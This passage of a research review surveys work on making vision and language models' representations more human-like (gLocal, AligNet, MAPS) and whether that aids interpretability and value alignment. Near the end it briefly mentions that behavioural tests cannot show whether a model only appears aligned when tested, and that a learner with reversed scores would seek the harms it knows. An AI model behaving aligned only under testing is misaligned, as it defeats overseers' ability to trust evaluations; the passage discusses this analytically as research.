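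In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each human choice with a different one from the same triplet. The method then either changed nothing or made the model substantially worse, which suggests that the gains depend on the content of the judgments and don't come from extra fitting alone. Models trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad-category tests but showed little or no gain elsewhere. The researchers guess that these models may lack the concepts people use, in which case a matrix can't bring them out.

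### AligNet

A matrix leaves the network itself alone. Retraining the whole network on human judgments is risky, because the judgments cover only one image of each THINGS object and a large model soon overfits. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, solved this by generating more judgments. Kornblith was one of nine authors of the paper, which *Nature* published in November 2025. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

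1. **Teacher.** The researchers fit a transformation on top of a strong vision model, SigLIP. They train it on estimated probabilities for the human choices, so that it also learns which triplets people find ambiguous. It agrees with people 61.7% of the time.
2. **Triplets.** They sort ImageNet's images into clusters using the teacher's representations, then draw two images from one cluster and a third from another. The teacher gives each possible pair a probability. This produces millions of artificial judgments on about a million images.
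3. **Student.** They retrain other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people at three levels of detail. The ranges below run across the models:

| Type of triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
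| Fine differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The students can exceed the rate of agreement between people because the target is the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give. The students also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models did before alignment, and substantially worse than the students. Both Gemini models are now old, so the comparison may no longer hold.

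With a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The most striking gain was 2.7-fold, on photographs of pets. Lampinen and Greff, two of the paper's authors, wrote that the method makes for "better vision models overall", which is a little strong when a fifth of the combinations didn't improve. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the human alignment, because the student models learn from SigLIP as well. The researchers compared AligNet with a version lacking that alignment, and every participant sided with AligNet more often where the two disagreed. However, that comparison measured agreement with people, not accuracy.

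E, Du and colleagues (2026) have since applied a related idea to multimodal language models in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. The models agreed more with people and stayed competitive on standard benchmarks, a more modest result than AligNet's.

### Which judgments help with which tasks?

People judge THINGS triplets by what kind of thing each object is. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which Kornblith co-wrote, instead used judgments of triplets from a dataset called NIGHTS. The images in each triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. Models retrained on these judgments improved in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on marking out the objects in a scene. They also got better at finding the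 same item of clothing in another photograph.

The retrained models mostly did worse at ordinary classification of natural images. Two nearly identical pictures can show different species, so a model that learns to group similar-looking images may lose the distinction between the species. Clothing retrieval improved quickly but began to decline after about 1,000 training steps.

When Sundaram and colleagues used the same number of THINGS triplets instead, performance on counting and clothing retrieval fell. This fits with the gLocal and AligNet results. Judgments about broad categories help a model generalise across broad categories, but only if the method preserves finer distinctions. They don't contain information about how many birds are in a picture.

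### What kinds of robustness did the studies test?

Most of the tests changed the style of the images or the members of a category. In the texture study, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches and from 7.7% to 14.9% on photographs repainted in other styles. Nearly all of that gain came by the time shape bias reached 48.7%. Raising it further to 62.2% made the preference for shape more human-like but added almost no robustness.

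AligNet improved every model on BREEDS, a set of benchmarks whose training and test images come from different subgroups of the same category. It also improved every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had found a similar pattern on ImageNet-A without retraining any models. By one of their measures, the five most human-like models scored 59.9%, the five in the middle 10.3% and the five least human-like 30.9%. Comparing these groups exaggerates the link, since across all the models, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between robustness and how far a model's agreement with people was from average were only about 0.15 to 0.24.

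Researchers call the ImageNet-A photographs "natural adversarial examples", but nobody altered them to fool a model. In a deliberate attack, someone makes small changes to an image's pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, until a particular model gets it wrong. Hermann and colleagues suggested that texture bias might be related to models' vulnerability to such attacks, but tests on sketches, repainted photographs, BREEDS and ImageNet-A don't measure that vulnerability. They also don't show whether a language model with more human-like representations would be harder to manipulate through its prompts.

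## Do human-like representations make a model easier to interpret or closer to human values

Human-like representations can help a system learn which actions people approve of, at least in small experiments, but they don't give it a reason to act on what it learns. Their effect on interpretability is less clear, partly because "interpretable" means different things in AI and neuroscience. Kornblith has co-written work on interpretability, but he seems to have stated no public view of his own on whether representational alignment helps with value alignment. The arguments about values come from other researchers, apart from a few passages in the joint position paper.

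### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers often call artificial neural networks black boxes, even though they can inspect every part. In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) explain this by separating two meanings of interpretability. In AI, interpreting a network means working out how its parts contribute to its output. In neuroscience, it means matching those parts to things neuroscientists study, such as brain areas or known brain processes.

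A network can be interpretable in the AI sense but not in the neuroscientific sense. Suppose engineers find a unit that responds to wheels and pushes the network towards the answer "car". They have interpreted that unit in the AI sense, but a neuroscientist can't interpret it if nothing in the brain corresponds to it. The neuroscientific standard also varies with the experiment. A model of brain scans needs parts that match regions of the scan, not single neurons.

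Some techniques are useful to both fields, such as generating the image that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. But Kar and colleagues argue that researchers can pursue the two aims in parallel and independently, so they don't predict that a brain-like network will be easier for an engineer to explain.

Kar and colleagues do recommend using primate behaviour and brain activity to choose between explanation methods. Different methods often give different explanations of the same network, and there is no agreed standard for which is right. They consider a method more promising, other things being equal, if its explanations match what primates rely on. They argue that the best networks increasingly make the same errors as people, so some similarity in mechanism is likely. They add that they are not proposing the brain as an ideal for AI to copy.

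This guide could mislead when a network and people rely on different features. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, while people look at the dog. A method that highlighted the dog would match people better than one that highlighted the snow, but it would be wrong about the network.

### Testing explanations on people

Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) put the proposal into practice in *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*. Many explanation methods produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. Nobody can compute such a map for a person, so the researchers compare behaviour. They blank out all but the map's highest-ranked pixels and check whether people and the network do well and badly on the same masked images.

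The 2024 study, a conference poster, used a network called AlexNet in place of human participants, because the researchers could compute its heat maps and so check the method. They made masked images from the heat maps of a second network, ResNet-50, and measured how accurately both networks classified them. They found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.003), which they took as strong agreement between the two networks' explanations.

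*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025), with Kornblith as third of four authors, extended the method to people. The researchers began with 11 networks and 12 explanation methods. The heat maps differed far more between explanation methods applied to one network than between separately trained copies of a network under one method. The researchers then ranked the methods by how closely one network's performance on masked images tracked another's. Scores ranged narrowly, from 0.66 for the worst method, Deconvolution, to 0.73 for the best, Noise Tunnel Saliency.

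Next, 56 people saw masked photographs for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects they had seen. The masks came from ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of right and wrong answers was closest to people's. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a mask has kept the evidence people normally use. When the researchers cut objects out of their backgrounds, people recognised 93% of them, but their accuracy on each cut-out correlated only 0.38 with accuracy on the original photograph. The lowest correlation for the heat-map images was 0.40, which is hardly better.

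The study mainly compared the heat-map images with images made using Bubbles, an older technique that reveals random patches of an image and needed about 36,000 human trials here. People were more accurate on the heat-map images. Their performance on those images also tracked their performance on the originals slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). ConvNeXt's performance on the masked images predicted which originals people would find hard about as well as Bubbles did, without new human trials.

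The evidence that the choice of method matters for people is weaker than reported. Muzellec and colleagues report that the best method beat the worst at predicting human performance, with p = 0.009. But their test statistic (t = 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The same comparison gave clearer results for two macaques, in their behaviour (p = 0.019) and in recordings from their visual cortex (p = 0.017).

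Some networks probably rely on roughly the same parts of a photograph as people do. Muzellec and colleagues didn't measure whether people find such a network easier to understand or can predict its next mistake. They also write that aligning models' strategies with people's "ensures that models attend to causally meaningful evidence". That claim is too strong, because people rely on misleading cues too. Muzellec and colleagues suggest masking words to test language models in the same way, but they tested only rapid recognition of still images.

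In their position paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe much interpretability research as building a bridge from a network's representations to simpler ones that people understand. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen" in some language models. This kind of research needs a reliable translation between the two sets of representations, but the network's overall similarity matrix doesn't have to resemble a human one.

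In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the stronger claim that human-like representations improve interpretability. One of their examples is a model that reasons through concepts people have named, such as a disease or the affected part of the body, so that a doctor can correct its reasoning midway. This advantage comes from building named concepts into the model, a much more specific change than making its similarity judgments agree more closely with people's.

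### From concepts to values

The argument linking human-like representations to human values starts from the fact that people express values in concepts. A rule against stealing is of little use to a system that groups thefts with unrelated acts. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that steals candy and gets a penalty. Its owner wants it to avoid similar harmful acts without having to try each one first. A robot that groups the theft with other events involving candy might learn only to leave candy alone.

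Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Rane and Sucholutsky had already tested a version of this idea with two other colleagues in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). That paper studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers what they want. The usual methods assume that the person fully understands the situation.

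In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings, and she doesn't know they are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks her ignorance will conclude that she prefers fast food. The two ways of reasoning are:

- **Usual method:** P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)
- **Joint method:** P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) × P(R, T′)

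R is what each destination is worth to Alice, T is how the streets really work, and T′ is how she thinks they work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she takes the route to her favourite place 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. On two maps she goes to the restaurant, and on a third, where the bakery is in plain reach, she goes to the bakery. An observer who starts with even odds on her preference, and assumes she knows about every open door, puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at:

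(0.05² × 0.95) / (0.05² × 0.95 + 0.95² × 0.05) = 5%

If the observer assumes a 50% chance that she thought the bakery was out of reach on the first two maps, the answer rises to about 91%.

Rane and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated mazes. When the simulated walker didn't know about the shortcuts and could reach its preferred goal on only one of three maps, the usual method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. They showed the same paths to 100 people, and 70% inferred the preference correctly in this hard case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's answers correlated 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the usual method's, though each correlation is based on only four cases.

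The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The joint method succeeded because it allowed Alice's representation of the streets to differ from its own. It needed a model of her concepts but didn't have to share them. The researchers also specified in advance which feature she might have missed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features and that a hand-built list would not be enough.

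### Learning what people approve of

Wynn and colleagues tested the link more directly, using a learner that predicts people's score for a new action from its similarity to actions it has already tried. With two familiar actions that are equally similar to the new one, their formula simplifies to:

predicted score = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores people gave the two familiar actions, s is the similarity between those actions, and c is the similarity of each to the new action. Suppose people score taking candy and shoplifting at −1 each, s is 0.6, and the new action is stealing a bicycle. A learner with c at 0.8, as people might have it, predicts 0.8 × (−2) / 1.6 = −1. A learner with c at 0.2 predicts only −0.25, which would make bicycle theft fairly harmless.

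In more than 2,300 simulated runs, the researchers gave learners a similarity matrix corrupted by varying amounts. More corruption led to lower scores and more immoral choices. With enough corruption, the learners did worse than a standard trial-and-error method that used no similarities. These runs are weak evidence about people because the researchers computed the uncorrupted matrix from the moral scores, so it was bound to help.

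Their experiment with human data is a better test, because they collected similarity judgments separately from morality judgments. It used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." The similarity matrices came from 16 models that turn text into vectors and from four versions of GPT. With each matrix, a learner spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving people's scores. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

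Learners with more human-like matrices earned higher scores in both phases and made fewer immoral choices while learning. The researchers repeated the experiment for ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty. The notable exception was ratings of how difficult an action is, where a human-like matrix gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. In a control experiment, they replaced the human scores with the number of characters in each description. The human matrix was then no longer the best choice, so the benefit seems specific to learning human judgments.

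The study used only 50 actions, all from the "Justice" category of one dataset, and the people who scored them were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues warn against using their data to decide whether a model is safe or moral. They describe representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who both worked on that study, go further in their own short paper and call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. The experiments show that a human-like matrix makes learning faster and safer, but not that a system can't learn human values without one.

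### Shared concepts, opposed aims

A system can represent harm exactly as people do and still not avoid it. Wynn and colleagues' learner avoids theft because its designers made it seek high scores and people gave theft low ones. If someone reversed the sign of every score, every prediction would reverse too, and the learner would predict a score of +1 for stealing the bicycle. The human-like matrix would then help the learner find the actions people most disapprove of as efficiently as it had helped the learner avoid them.

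People can also share concepts and want different things. Two voters may agree about what a tax is and which taxes are alike, but disagree about whether to raise one. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept a version of this point in the position paper, where they write that resolving a disagreement requires considering both differences of opinion and differences in how each side represents the subject. Better-matched concepts can reduce the differences in representation without resolving the differences of opinion.

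The position paper makes only modest claims about AI and values. On pages 14 and 15 of the October 2025 journal version, the group note that researchers usually judge value alignment by a model's behaviour, but that behaviour can't show whether the model will stay aligned or only appears aligned during a test. They ask whether representational alignment could help. Their one example is 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who looked for dimensions of a model's representations related to honesty and adjusted them to make the model behave more honestly.

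The group infers from this that human-like structure could be useful, "at the very least as pre-conditioning for more targeted interventions". The inference is loose, because adjusting a model's honesty in this way requires a dimension that tracks honesty in that model, and a model could have one even if it grouped most other things in ways no person would.

The group say on page 35 that representational alignment is neither necessary for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them, since systems with different representations can behave alike. They still consider it worth studying, because a system's initial representations limit what it will learn to do, and because comparing representations may help researchers find the cause of bad behaviour. They also warn on page 36 that human-like systems might make AI-generated text harder to detect, and that developers must decide which people a system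 should resemble. The group don't attribute any of these views to Kornblith in particular.

The best reply to the objection is that human-like concepts might help people find and change what a model does with its knowledge. Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment* made this a central question. The 2024 workshop had already asked about the link with value alignment, and for 2026 the organisers moved from how to measure representational alignment to what researchers can conclude from it and do with it. They asked when it lets people intervene on a system's behaviour, which they connected with building "safer, steerable models". They also asked whether people can control when and how a model applies something it knows, which is the problem posed by a model that understands harm but causes it anyway.
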